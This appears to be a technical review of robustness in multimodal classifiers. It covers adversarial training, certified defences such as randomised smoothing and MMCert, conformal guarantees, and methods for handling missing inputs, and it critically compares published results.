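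The researchers added the penalty to four fast adversarial training methods, which attack each example in a single step. They tested the models on sentiment (CMU-MOSEI), humour in talks (UR-FUNNY) and digits presented as images and sound (AVMNIST). The gains, reported as 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 per cent, are in percentage points, and each is the largest on its dataset across several training methods and attacks. The table shows the comparison that produced each gain, along with the average gain over all four training methods under PGD. In these results, λ is 0.5, and accuracy counts only samples that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack.

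| Dataset | Without VARMAT | With VARMAT | Largest gain | Average gain under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | 55.76 | 68.49 | 12.73 | 6.3 |
| UR-FUNNY | 35.82 | 58.03 | 22.21 | 12.5 |
| AVMNIST | 1.55 | 12.74 | 11.19 | 5.0 |

The gains are consistent, but they do not always produce a useful classifier. On AVMNIST, no model scored more than about 15 per cent under attack at this strength, and random guessing among the ten digits would score about 10 per cent. UR-FUNNY has only two labels, so if about half the clips are humorous, a model that always predicted the same label would score about 50 per cent under any attack, not far below VARMAT's 58.

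In most of these tests, the researchers attacked all the inputs together. When they attacked one input at a time on CMU-MOSEI, VARMAT improved robustness most for the more vulnerable inputs and preserved it for the others.

The larger limitation is that the attacks changed features, and the altered features may not correspond to any real recording or sentence. In the paper's rough test on the inputs themselves, VARMAT scored between 9.58 and 53.67 per cent depending on the training method, compared with 65 to 69 per cent under the feature attacks. The altered inputs could go beyond their natural range, and the paper gives no results for the same models without VARMAT, so the test does not show whether the penalty helped.

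The same test does show how misleading feature attacks can be. With one training method, the version that penalised the whole product scored 72.80 per cent when the attack changed the features, and would have been the best defence judged by those attacks alone. It scored 2.76 per cent when the attack changed the inputs.

### Costs in clean accuracy and computation

Yang, Lin and colleagues kept the encoders fixed partly to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training often causes, and this largely worked. Compared with the undefended model, odd-one-out fusion raised clean accuracy from 30.2 to 31.4 per cent on kitchen actions and from 79.8 to 82.0 per cent on sentiment, but lowered the score for cars from 93.5 to 90.6.

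Adversarial training reduced accuracy far more in the camera and lidar detectors than in the video classifiers of Yang, Wei and colleagues. The size of the attacks may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues resized images to 640 by 640 pixels, so changing every colour value by 2 out of 255 gives a Euclidean distance of up to 8.7, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. The video classifiers were trained and tested with much smaller changes, so they would be expected to lose less accuracy. The difference in task may also matter, since the detectors locate objects and the video classifiers label clips. VARMAT changed clean accuracy by about one point or less on CMU-MOSEI, but lowered it from 67.7 to 62.2 per cent on AVMNIST with one training method.

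Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the model has to process each example several times. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations before each weight update. Training with odd-one-out fusion attacks each input separately, so with three inputs and ten-step attacks, every training example needs thirty gradient computations.

Yang, Lin and colleagues note that their method trains only about 3.3 per cent of the car detector's parameters. But it trains about 65 per cent of the kitchen-action model, because the fusion network has 57.9 million parameters and the fixed encoders have 30.8 million. The attacks also require gradients through the fixed encoders to reach the inputs, so the method saves less computation than one would expect from the parameter count.

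Single-step attacks take much less computation, and Wang and colleagues used them in training, as did the VARMAT researchers. The VARMAT researchers report that the gradient penalty adds a small, constant amount of time per batch. For CRMT, one round of the two steps was enough on UCF-101, and further rounds brought only small improvements.

*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for adversarial training on video by exploiting the similarity between neighbouring frames. The method divides a clip into segments, computes one harmful change from a sample of the frames in each segment, and applies it to the whole segment. Sampling more frames made the trained model more robust, but the gains diminished and training took longer.

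### Stronger attacks and newer evidence

A defence may work only against the kind of attack used in its training, so tests by other researchers are especially valuable. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack for audio-visual models that targets features that stay constant over time and pushes audio and visual features apart. They used it against several defences on Kinetics-Sounds, with full access to the defended models.

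Methods that included adversarial training did better than the others by 10.9 percentage points. CRMT with adversarial training came second, on average 2.28 points behind the study's own method, which varies the difficulty of the attacks during training. CRMT's result is encouraging because its designers had not prepared it for this attack. But the attack altered both inputs, so the result provides little evidence about the remaining imbalance between sound and vision. The comparison also did not include odd-one-out fusion.

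*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) gives further reason for caution, although it does not directly break any of these four defences. It reviews four others, which use diffusion-style processes to protect text classifiers and multimodal language models, and reports that nobody had yet tested any of them with an adaptive attack that computes gradients through the cleaning step. Odd-one-out fusion has at least passed a test of this kind, but the attack ran for only ten steps.

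*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the success of adversarial training can depend on the image encoder. Training a model with a standard image encoder on attacked examples lowered its average accuracy on questions about clean images from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent, and a strong combination of attacks still reduced its accuracy to zero. Training succeeded when the model started with an already robust image encoder. These models generate text, so the result may not apply to classifiers, but it raises the question of how much protection a defence with fixed, non-robust encoders can provide.

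Some fusion designs also resist attacks on one sensor without special training. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine a camera with radar. In one detector, CRN, strong vertical motion blur in the camera image reduced mean average precision from 47.3 to 35.4. In a separate test, adding 200 per cent errors to the radar's distance readings reduced it only from 57.5 to 53.0.

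Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference partly to how such models filter radar data. Detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one of these objects and give uncertain points less weight, so a false radar point in an empty part of the scene has little effect. Radar data does much less to correct errors in the camera image. The attacks also used fixed distortions rather than searching for the most harmful change, so the radar input may be less secure than these results suggest.

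## What can be guaranteed about a classifier under attack?

For some classifiers, a mathematical certificate can guarantee that no attack within a stated limit will change the label. The defences described so far offer no such guarantee, because researchers tested them only against particular attacks. Certificates exist for multimodal classifiers, but they still cover only small changes.

### Why surviving an attack proves little

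*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which each new defence leads to a new attack. Adversarial training withstood single-step attacks, so researchers developed multi-step ones. Defensive distillation countered those, until other attacks defeated it too.

A certificate for an input x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

where r is the certified radius. The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The Lipschitz bound for two encoders is a certificate of this kind, provided that the constants are known. Another approach calculates the range of values that each layer could produce, but the time and memory this takes grow with the size of the model. Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the layers at all.

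### Randomised smoothing

For an image, randomised smoothing has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Output the label that wins the most votes.
4. Calculate how far an attacker could shift the vote.

The last step is possible because the noise hides small changes. Most noisy copies of the original image could almost as easily have been noisy copies of the altered one, so the two votes cannot differ much. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has at least a share p₁ of the vote. After an attack of Euclidean size d, its share is still at least

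Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, an attack of size 0.5 can reduce the share to 0.61 at worst. If the runner-up has at most a share p₂, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

or 0.64 when p₂ is 0.1.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, which has to work well on noisy images for the vote to be accurate. This much noise typically moves an image of 150,000 values by a distance of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius. The vote shares are estimated from a limited number of copies, so the certificate has a small probability of error, which the designer chooses in advance.

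If an attacker can alter only the frames of a video, the designer can add noise to the frames and leave the soundtrack clean. The robustness proof then treats the soundtrack as a fixed part of the classifier. If the attacker can choose which input to alter, the designer must add noise to both.

### Voting on small samples of each input

Wang, Fu and colleagues describe *MMCert* (2024) as the first certified defence for multimodal models. It drops most of the input instead of adding noise. Each modality i is a list of nᵢ elements, such as pixels or frames, and MMCert makes a random version of the input by keeping only kᵢ elements from each modality. It classifies many such versions and takes the most common label. The attacker may change up to rᵢ elements of each modality in any way.

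Let q be the probability that a random version contains no altered element. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k elements from n, this is

q = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] × [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)]

The attack cannot affect those versions. At worst, the winning label loses all the others, a share of 1 − q, and the runner-up gains them. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the label is therefore certain to stay the same if

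p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − q)

In a uni-modal attack, the budget for the clean input is zero, so its factor in q is 1.

The main test used RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which actors express eight emotions. For each clip, MMCert took a vote over 100 random versions, each keeping 5 of the 108 video frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio frames. If 97 of these versions are labelled "happy", the true share among all possible versions is almost certainly at least 0.85. That leaves at most 0.15 for any other label, so the proven lead is 0.70.

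| Altered video frames | Altered audio frames | q | Lead required | Certified with a lead of 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 0 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.19 | Yes |
| 8 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.78 | No |

This clip is safe from an attack on eight frames of either input, even if the attacker's choice of input is unknown, but not from an attack on both. With the same lead, the certificate would cover up to 33 altered audio frames if the video were clean.

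If only the video can be attacked, the designer can also keep the whole soundtrack in every version. This should improve accuracy without weakening the guarantee, because the factor for the audio is 1 however much of it MMCert keeps. Wang and colleagues found a milder form of the same effect when they segmented road scenes using a colour image and a depth map. When the attacker could alter more pixels of the depth map, they got the best results by sampling fewer pixels from it and more from the colour image.

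### How much MMCert certifies

Certified accuracy is the share of test samples whose predicted label is correct and guaranteed not to change. MMCert's certified accuracy on RAVDESS was over 40 per cent with eight altered frames in each input. Randomised ablation, an earlier method that draws one sample from all the elements together, had a certified accuracy of zero in the same test.

Part of that gap comes from the small number of versions. Randomised ablation kept 3,000 of the 79,488 elements, so each version had only a 0.54 probability of excluding all 16 altered ones. The required lead was therefore 0.92, but even a unanimous vote of 100 versions proves a lead of only about 0.83. With 10,000 versions, a unanimous vote would have been enough. MMCert still has an advantage, because it can keep a smaller share of the audio than of the video.

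By the same arithmetic, altered frames are harder to certify against than deleted ones, because deleting frames can only take votes away from the winner, while altering them can also give votes to the runner-up. The table shows the results for changes to ten frames of each input.

| Change to the frames | Lead required | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 0.93 | 0% |
| Added | 0.78 | Over 40% |
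| Deleted | 0.46 | Over 60% |

These budgets are very small for sound. If the video runs at 30 frames per second, a clip lasts 3.6 seconds and eight audio frames last less than half a millisecond. MMCert also counts how many elements change, regardless of how much each one changes. The attacks on kitchen videos and film reviews changed every frame slightly, so they would count as changing all 108 video frames, while even a perfect vote could certify at most 13.

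### Noise in an image and its text

A certificate for images with text has to combine two budgets, one for pixels and one for words. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replace some tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads. Their certificate covers an image change of Euclidean size up to ε combined with changes to up to d tokens.

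Certifying each input separately would not be enough, because each certificate assumes that the other input is clean. The joint proof compares how probable each noisy version z is before and after an attack:

γ(z) = γ₁(text) × γ₂(image)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the probabilities after the attack divided by those before it, and γ is their product. In the worst case, all the votes for the original label come from the versions with the smallest γ, which the attack makes rarer. A version with slightly altered text and a favourable image can have the same γ as one with the reverse, so separate limits on γ₁ and γ₂ cannot describe the worst case. The proof instead uses the single cut-off on γ that matches the observed vote to calculate how much of the vote would remain after the attack.

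The calculation is simplest if the noise hides each token with probability β instead of replacing it. An attacker who changes d tokens leaves a version unaffected only if the noise hides all of them, which has a probability of βᵈ. If p is the original label's share of the vote, its share after the attack is at least

βᵈ × Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − 1 + βᵈ) / βᵈ) − ε/σ)

provided that p is greater than 1 − βᵈ. Otherwise the method guarantees nothing. Take β = 0.25 and p = 0.9. An image attack with ε = σ leaves at least 61 per cent of the vote, but changing one token leaves only 15 per cent, and doing both leaves 6 per cent. With two changed tokens, p would have to exceed 0.94.

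### Why one changed word matters so much

Delattre and colleagues tested their method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies a picture and its accompanying text as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 examples from Hateful Memes in which the picture and the text were each safe alone but unsafe together.

When the attacker could only add tokens at the end, the joint certificate was nearly as strong as separate text-only and image-only certificates. On 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for the text-only one. With one added token, it covered image changes of up to 3.76 on average, compared with 3.99 for the image-only one.

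When the attacker could change any token, the averages fell to 1.02 tokens for the text-only certificate and 0.33 for the joint one. Since each example's budget is a whole number, the joint certificate covered one or more edits in at most a third of the examples. As the permitted image change grew, certified accuracy also fell much faster than it did with the text unchanged.

A single word can change a meme's meaning. For example, replacing "love" with "hate" in the text "Look how many people love you" can change the model's answer. The correct answer may change too, in which case no certificate should cover the edit.

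Another reason is that protecting against any edit requires the method to replace words throughout the text, whereas protecting against added tokens requires noise only at the end, which leaves the original words intact. With a quarter of all tokens replaced at random, accuracy fell from 100 to 32.4 per cent before any attack, compared with 94.9 per cent when only added tokens were noisy. With that much noise throughout the text, the winning margin in the vote is rarely large enough to withstand losing the versions in which the edited word is visible.

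These results also depend on an unusually low threshold. The smoothed filter labels a meme unsafe if more than 0.0046 per cent of its noisy versions are classified as unsafe, so about four such votes in 10,000 are enough to establish the label. This makes the label "unsafe" easy to certify but could also make the filter flag many harmless posts.

The same paper reports that MMCert-style sampling certified none of about 100 memes, even when it kept half of the text and image. Random sampling can easily remove the one word or part of the picture that gives the combination its meaning. MMCert suits inputs such as video, where many frames carry similar information. However, the average share of unsafe votes was 12 per cent, so some memes must have been well above the 0.0046 per cent threshold. The comparison probably required a majority instead, a much stricter test than the hybrid method had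 to pass.

### What certificates leave out

A certified label can be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input and so has a certificate for all of them. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which guarantees that small further changes will not correct the label. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

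*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates as a way out of the cycle of attacks and defences. It treats resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. Certified accuracy on labelled test data is useful evidence because it counts only correct predictions, but a certificate for a new input does not show that the prediction is correct.

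Many physical changes exceed these budgets. When the car ahead turns slightly, many pixels and lidar points change. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, therefore describe the change by its angle. They test the detector at many closely spaced angles and use smoothing to cover the gaps between them, with a separate noise level for each sensor. In a driving simulator, they certified that a camera-lidar detector would find the rotated car in 100 per cent of cases, about 25 percentage points more than for single-sensor models.

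That guarantee assumes that the scene changes smoothly enough between neighbouring angles, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment but did not prove. It also covers only the kinds of movement they specified. Both sensors recorded the same real movement, so the result does not show how the detector would perform if one sensor supplied false data.

Smoothing is slow as well. With 10,000 noisy versions, the hybrid method took about 500 seconds per input on an H100, a high-end data-centre chip. A faster variant took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes. These times may be acceptable for checking a sample of posts, but not for a car that has to react at once.

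### Guarantees when an input is missing

These certificates cover the loss of a whole input only if its removal is one of the permitted changes. In MMCert, deleting the entire soundtrack leaves no audio frames to sample, so q is zero. But if the system always replaces a missing input with the same placeholder, removal is a single change, and one extra run can check it. Smoothing can then certify the remaining inputs against small attacks while the placeholder is in use.

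Newer work instead guarantees how often the set of labels a classifier returns includes the correct one. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) scores how poorly each label fits an example, and uses calibration examples with known labels to set a threshold that about 90 per cent of the correct labels meet. For a new example, it returns every label that meets the threshold. Each combination of available inputs has its own threshold, so the 90 per cent target applies to each combination separately.

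On AVMNIST, with either the image or the sound missing, the sets produced with a single shared threshold included the correct digit only 66.7 per cent of the time. Separate thresholds raised this to 88.9 per cent, but the average set size across all conditions grew from 1.79 to 5.65 of the ten digits. On UR-FUNNY, the average set contained 1.72 of the two labels, so at least 72 per cent of the sets contained both and gave no indication of whether the clip was funny.

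*Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) applies the same idea to predicted numbers such as prices. Calibrating separately for each pattern of missing inputs recovered up to 19.5 percentage points of coverage. A 95 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 calibration examples for every pattern, and five inputs have 31 possible patterns.

These guarantees are averages over many cases, whereas a certificate covers the worst change to one input. They also require the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, roughly meaning that both come from the same source in no particular order. An attacker can break this condition by removing the soundtrack only from clips that the model would then misclassify. The correct label may then be missing from the set far more often than the guarantee allows.

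## Can a classifier be made to work when an input is missing?

With suitable training, a classifier that has lost an input can do about as well as a model trained only on the remaining inputs, which removes most of the dependence loss. The information loss remains, because no method can recover information that only the missing input carried. Researchers have tried changing the training, adding small sets of parameters, reconstructing the missing input and editing models that are already trained. The simplest methods often do as well as the elaborate ones.

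### Hiding inputs during training

The most common remedy is to replace randomly chosen inputs with a placeholder during training. The model then learns that the placeholder marks a missing input, and it is trained to classify when any of the inputs is missing.

The designer has to choose how often to hide an input during training. In *What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) varied this rate on the AVE video dataset, using pretrained encoders. Accuracy without video was 85.1 per cent when they hid nothing, 86.9 per cent when they hid each input with probability 0.3, and 85.9 per cent at 0.5. At 0.5, accuracy on complete clips also fell, from 95.0 to 93.4 per cent.

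Training on incomplete data does not always help. Ma and colleagues trained and tested the transformer ViLT with only 30 per cent of the texts. Its F1 score on film genres was higher than after training on complete pairs (40.4 against 31.2), but its accuracy on Food-101 was lower (44.3 against 65.9 per cent). If the same texts were missing throughout training, the model had much less text to learn from than if different texts had been hidden at random each time.

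They conclude that this simple method does not work, because it did worse than an image-only model on Food-101 and Hateful Memes. But the scores they list for the image-only model in this comparison are those of the undefended ViLT. The image-only model scored 56.3 on Hateful Memes and the simple method scored 59.7, so the simple method beat the image-only model on two of the three datasets.

### Three tasks in one transformer

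Ma and colleagues' own remedy trains ViLT on three tasks together: classifying from the image, from the text, and from both. The training loss is a weighted sum:

λ₁L(image) + λ₂L(text) + λ₃L(image and text)

Each task has its own classification token. Attention masks stop the image task's token from using the text and the text task's token from using the image. Without the masks, the image task could rely on text during training and fail when the text was missing. On MM-IMDb with 10% of the texts available, removing the masks lowered the F1 score from 37.3 to 23.0, about the same as the undefended model's 23.1.

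The method also searches for the layer where fusion should start. If each of the twelve layers could either fuse image and text or not, there would be 4,096 possible designs. Ma and colleagues assume that fusion continues to the last layer once it starts, which leaves twelve. Training alternates between updating the model's weights on training data and updating a score for each possible starting layer on validation data. They then fix the best starting layer and retrain the model.

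The table shows the results with a tenth of the texts present.

| Dataset | Undefended ViLT | Three tasks and layer search | Image-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb (F1) | 23.1 | 37.3 | 35.0 |
| Food-101 (accuracy) | 58.4 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes (AUROC) | 58.0 | 59.6 | 56.3 |

It is less clear which part of the method produces the gain. On MM-IMDb, the three tasks without the layer search scored 22.6, and the search without the three tasks scored 17.3. Both scores are below the undefended score, so the parts helped only in combination. Ma and colleagues still describe both as improvements. They also acknowledge that the method guarantees only that results will be no worse than a unimodal model's, which may not be good enough for a self-driving car.

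### Unimodal training first

A jointly trained encoder may learn too little from its own input, and hiding other inputs does not fully correct this. Li and colleagues' method, UME-MMA, therefore first trains a separate model on each input. It then trains the models together, averaging their outputs and hiding one input at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy when an input is replaced with zeros during testing.

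| Dataset | Missing input | Ordinary joint training | UME-MMA | Unimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVE | Video | 13.1 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| AVE | Sound | 63.1 | 72.1 | 73.3 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Video | 17.1 | 27.3 | 26.8 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Sound | 57.5 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| AVMNIST | Image | 66.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| AVMNIST | Sound | 17.1 | 97.2 | 97.3 |

UME-MMA stays within 1.2 points of the unimodal model in every row, so it removes nearly all the dependence loss. It is also slightly more accurate than ordinary joint training on complete data.

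How much each step matters depends on the dataset. On AVE without video, hiding inputs alone gave 23.8 per cent, unimodal training alone gave 18.9 per cent, and the two together gave 36.3 per cent. On AVMNIST without the image, hiding inputs alone gave 95.2 per cent, perhaps because the spoken digits are easy enough for the sound encoder to learn well even in joint training.

### Learning from the other inputs

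*Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (Mena, Ienco and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to outperform separate unimodal models. Each sensor has its own encoder and classifier, and the system averages the class probabilities from whichever sensors are present. Training moves each sensor's prediction towards two targets: the correct label and the average over all the sensors. For example, if the average probability for "cereals" is 0.8 and radar alone gives 0.4, the second target moves the radar prediction towards 0.8.

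The method has two versions, FullCo and Co-Miss. FullCo trains each sensor's classifier separately. Co-Miss trains the average prediction of every possible combination of sensors, of which there are 15 for four sensors and 1,023 for ten. Both versions also train the encoders to separate features shared across sensors from those specific to one sensor.

On a crop recognition task with optical images, radar, weather and terrain data, both versions beat a baseline that also averages separate predictions but replaces missing sensor data with zeros. With one sensor missing, Co-Miss had an average F1 score of 76.5, compared with 64.7 for the baseline. With only one sensor left, FullCo scored 55.8, compared with 31.5 for the baseline and 49.1 for separately trained single-sensor models. Training an encoder alongside other inputs can evidently improve what it learns from its own input, so the score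 of a separately trained single-sensor model is not an upper limit.

The teaching explains only a small part of the gain. Without it, the score with one sensor left was still 53.4. Much of the advantage over the baseline may come from leaving missing sensors out of the average, whereas the baseline includes predictions computed from zeros.

The methods did less well at recognising activities from 19 body-worn and other sensors. With one sensor left, FullCo scored 56.4 and Co-Miss 43.3, while separate single-sensor models scored 59.1. An older method called DML, in which the classifiers also learn from each other, scored 60.5.

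### A few parameters for each pattern

A designer can adjust the model to whichever inputs are present instead of training one set of weights to handle every case. M inputs can be missing in 2ᴹ − 2 patterns, excluding the cases where all or none are missing. That makes two patterns for two inputs, six for three and 1,022 for ten, so training a full model for each pattern soon becomes impractical.

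Reza, Prater-Bennette and Asif (2023), in *Robust Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities via Parameter-Efficient Adaptation*, keep the multimodal model's weights fixed and train a small set of extra parameters for each pattern. After each layer in the encoders and the fusion step, the features h become

γ ⊙ h + β

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The scale γ and shift β depend on the pattern but not on the sample. In Kim and Ghosh's linear model with an even split, for example, doubling the camera's copy of the shared information would make up for the lidar's missing copy. The system can return to the original scale when the lidar comes back.

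In the main tests, the model labels every pixel of an image. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. A dedicated model is a full network trained only on the remaining input.

| Dataset | Remaining input | Original model | Adapted model | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUDv2 | Colour | 51.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| NYUDv2 | Depth | 5.3 | 36.7 | 33.5 |
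| MFNet | Colour | 53.7 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| MFNet | Thermal | 35.5 | 50.9 | 53.3 |

With all its inputs, the original model scored 56.3 on NYUDv2 and 60.1 on MFNet. With depth alone, its NYUDv2 score fell by 51.0 points to 5.3. The dedicated model scored 33.5 from the same input, so 28.2 points of the drop were dependence loss and the other 22.8 were information loss. Reza and colleagues attribute the collapse to a design that treats colour as the main input and everything else as a supplement.

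The gains in sentiment analysis look larger than they are. On CMU-MOSEI with audio alone, adaptation raised accuracy from 37.15 to 62.85 per cent. The original model's F1 score of 20.12 is what a constant answer would produce, and because the two accuracies add up to 100, switching to the opposite constant answer would have given the same gain. That switch would have given an F1 score of only 48.5, while the adapted model scored 55.55, so the model did learn something from the audio, but much less than the gain of 25.7 points in accuracy suggests.

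Each set of parameters is small, adding about 0.8 million to the 116.6 million in the network used for the pixel tests. Six sets of that size would add under 5 million, but 1,022 would add about 800 million, so using small sets keeps the total down but doesn't stop it from growing exponentially. The system also has to know which input is missing, or it will load the wrong set.

### Reconstructing the missing input

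Other methods estimate the missing input, or its features, from the remaining inputs. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* by Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), recent methods based on information theory mostly reconstruct compressed features instead of raw images or sounds.

Reconstruction cannot add information about the label. Suppose the second input X₂ is missing and the system computes an estimate X̂₂ from X₁. Then

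I(X₁, X̂₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

The first input, X₁, already contains the redundant information R and its own unique information U₁, but the missing input's unique information U₂ and the synergy S stay lost. A model can estimate roughly what the lidar would have recorded from a camera image of a car, but not an exact distance that the image does not reveal.

Li and colleagues turn the loss into a lower limit on the error rate. Let H be the uncertainty about the label that remains when both inputs are present. In bits, the error rate without X₂ is at least

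(H + U₂ + S − 1) / log₂(number of classes)

Suppose there are 16 classes, the inputs together determine the label (H = 0), and 2 bits of information about the label are available only with the help of X₂. Any classifier without X₂ must then be wrong at least a quarter of the time. This limit applies to every remedy, including those that do not reconstruct anything.

Reconstruction can still help a particular classifier, because it puts redundant information in the form that the fusion step expects. CyIN's gains on IEMOCAP are an example. Sui and colleagues tested another reconstruction method, SMIL, on text-image models with the image missing. Compared with an empty image input, SMIL raised the F1 score on SNLI-VE from 66.35 to 72.20 but slightly lowered it on Hateful Memes and IU-XRay. All three scores were below those of a text-only model.

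Filling in missing input poorly can hurt a classifier more than leaving it blank. Zheng and colleagues filled in missing parts of the PTB-XL electrocardiograms with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a signal step by step. They trained classifiers either on these reconstructed signals or on signals with zeros in the missing parts. These are the AUROC scores when half of the data was missing.

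| Classifier | Gaps, zeros | Gaps, reconstructed | Channels missing, zeros | Channels missing, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 79.8 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| Flex-MoE | 70.6 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 67.8 |
| ShaSpec | 85.8 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 82.5 |

Reconstruction helped when channels had gaps but did harm when whole channels were missing. Flex-MoE's F1 score with missing channels fell from 46.1 to 34.1.

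The diffusion model processed each channel separately. It could fill a gap within a channel using the heartbeats on either side, but if the whole channel was missing, it had no data from that patient and could only generate a plausible signal. That signal may be mistaken for evidence about the patient, whereas zeros at least show that the channel is missing.

The experiment therefore does not test reconstruction from other inputs, which might work very well on these data. In a standard electrocardiogram, lead III is defined as lead II minus lead I, so a system that had leads I and II could restore lead III exactly.

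### Editing a trained model

Geodesic Unlearning, the method of Sui and colleagues, changes one layer of a finished model. It builds on their finding that training with images rotates a layer's strongest input directions. The edit has four steps:

1. Train a text-only reference model with the same architecture.
2. Choose a layer that has rotated a lot and whose features separate the model's errors from its correct answers.
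3. Split the layer's weight matrix into a part for its k strongest input directions and a remainder.
4. Rotate those directions part of the way towards the reference model's, then put the matrix back together.

In symbols, the new matrix is

W′ = R + UΣV(η)ᵀ

where R is now the remainder, U holds the output directions and Σ their strengths. Only the input directions V change. The setting η controls how far they turn, so with η = 0.5 a direction that is 16 degrees from its counterpart moves 8 degrees closer. The method takes the shortest path between the two sets of directions, so for a given amount of rotation no other edit gets closer to the reference.

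The table shows F1 scores without the image for the basic cross-attention model.

| Dataset | Before the edit | After the edit | Text-only reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 57.63 | 60.88 | 68.41 |
| IU-XRay | 80.00 | 81.41 | 80.97 |
| SNLI-VE | 66.35 | 74.41 | 81.85 |

The edit removed about half of the dependence loss on SNLI-VE and 30 per cent on Hateful Memes. On IU-XRay, where there was little loss to remove, the edited model slightly outscored the reference. The score on complete SNLI-VE pairs fell by only 0.11.

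The need for a reference model weakens the case for the method. Anyone who has trained that model could use it whenever the image is missing, and it scores 7 points higher than the edited model on SNLI-VE. With editing, however, the finished system stores only one model and does not have to detect when the image is missing.

Sui and colleagues also retrained the models from scratch on samples with and without images. On SNLI-VE without images, retraining raised the cross-attention model's score by 13.57 points, compared with 8.06 for the edit. BLIP-2's score rose by 4.41 points with retraining and 0.01 with the edit. Retraining lowered the two models' scores on complete pairs by 0.94 and 0.53 points, respectively. For the cross-attention model, retraining took 43 minutes, while training the reference and making the edit took 36. Hiding images during training looks like the better way to handle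 missing images if the designer can still retrain the model.

### Do specialised methods beat a simple one?

Most of these gains were reported in papers that proposed the winning method. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) rebuilt 19 published multimodal methods in *Fusion or Confusion?* and tested them on nine datasets under the same conditions. Their simple baseline gives each input its own encoder and combines the features in a transformer. If an input is missing, an attention mask leaves it out, without reconstruction or an extra loss term.

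Three specialised methods for handling missing inputs were tested on MIMIC Symile, a hospital dataset with blood tests, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. IMDer reconstructs missing features by diffusion, MMP estimates them by projection, and ShaSpec separates shared from specific features. At several missing rates, none of the three reliably beat the baseline. IMDer also took 203 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 14.6 seconds for the baseline.

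The baseline is itself a remedy, because it trains on incomplete samples and ignores missing inputs. The result suggests that a careful version of it may provide most of the available benefit, not that remedies are useless.

Rheude and colleagues trace part of the published advantage to how researchers run their tests. None of the multimodal papers they surveyed reported tuning the settings of the methods being compared, and only 11 per cent used cross-validation, which repeats the test on different splits of the data. Under the instructions in IMDer's public code, users start with a model trained on complete data and then train it further on the same dataset with inputs missing, so the model has already learned from the inputs that are supposed to be absent.

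The same concern applies to newer work by Mena and colleagues. They kept the competing methods at their original default settings, so some of their method's lead of about 4 points on the crop data may come from those settings being a poor fit.

The evidence from *Fusion or Confusion?* has limits too. The missing-input test used one dataset, on which even the best of the 19 methods reached an AUROC of only 66, so a good method had little room to stand out. The search for settings also started from values that suited the baseline, which may have given it an advantage, but a full search for one of the other methods did not change the conclusions.

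Using a better encoder may matter more than improving the method for handling missing inputs. Li and colleagues trained UME-MMA on MM-IMDb with only a tenth of the texts. It scored 45.3 with an older image encoder, below the 49.5 reported for SMIL, and 60.1 with a large pretrained encoder.

### A separate model, or no answer

A designer can also leave the multimodal model unchanged and switch to a unimodal model when an input is missing. This avoids the dependence loss by definition. Li and colleagues themselves say switching is the best option if the system knows which input is missing.

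Ma and colleagues' results on Food-101 show how strong this option is. Suppose a system used the ordinary ViLT for complete samples (91.9 per cent correct) and the image-only model for the rest (71.5 per cent). With a tenth of the texts present, its expected accuracy would be

0.1 × 91.9 + 0.9 × 71.5 = 73.5 per cent

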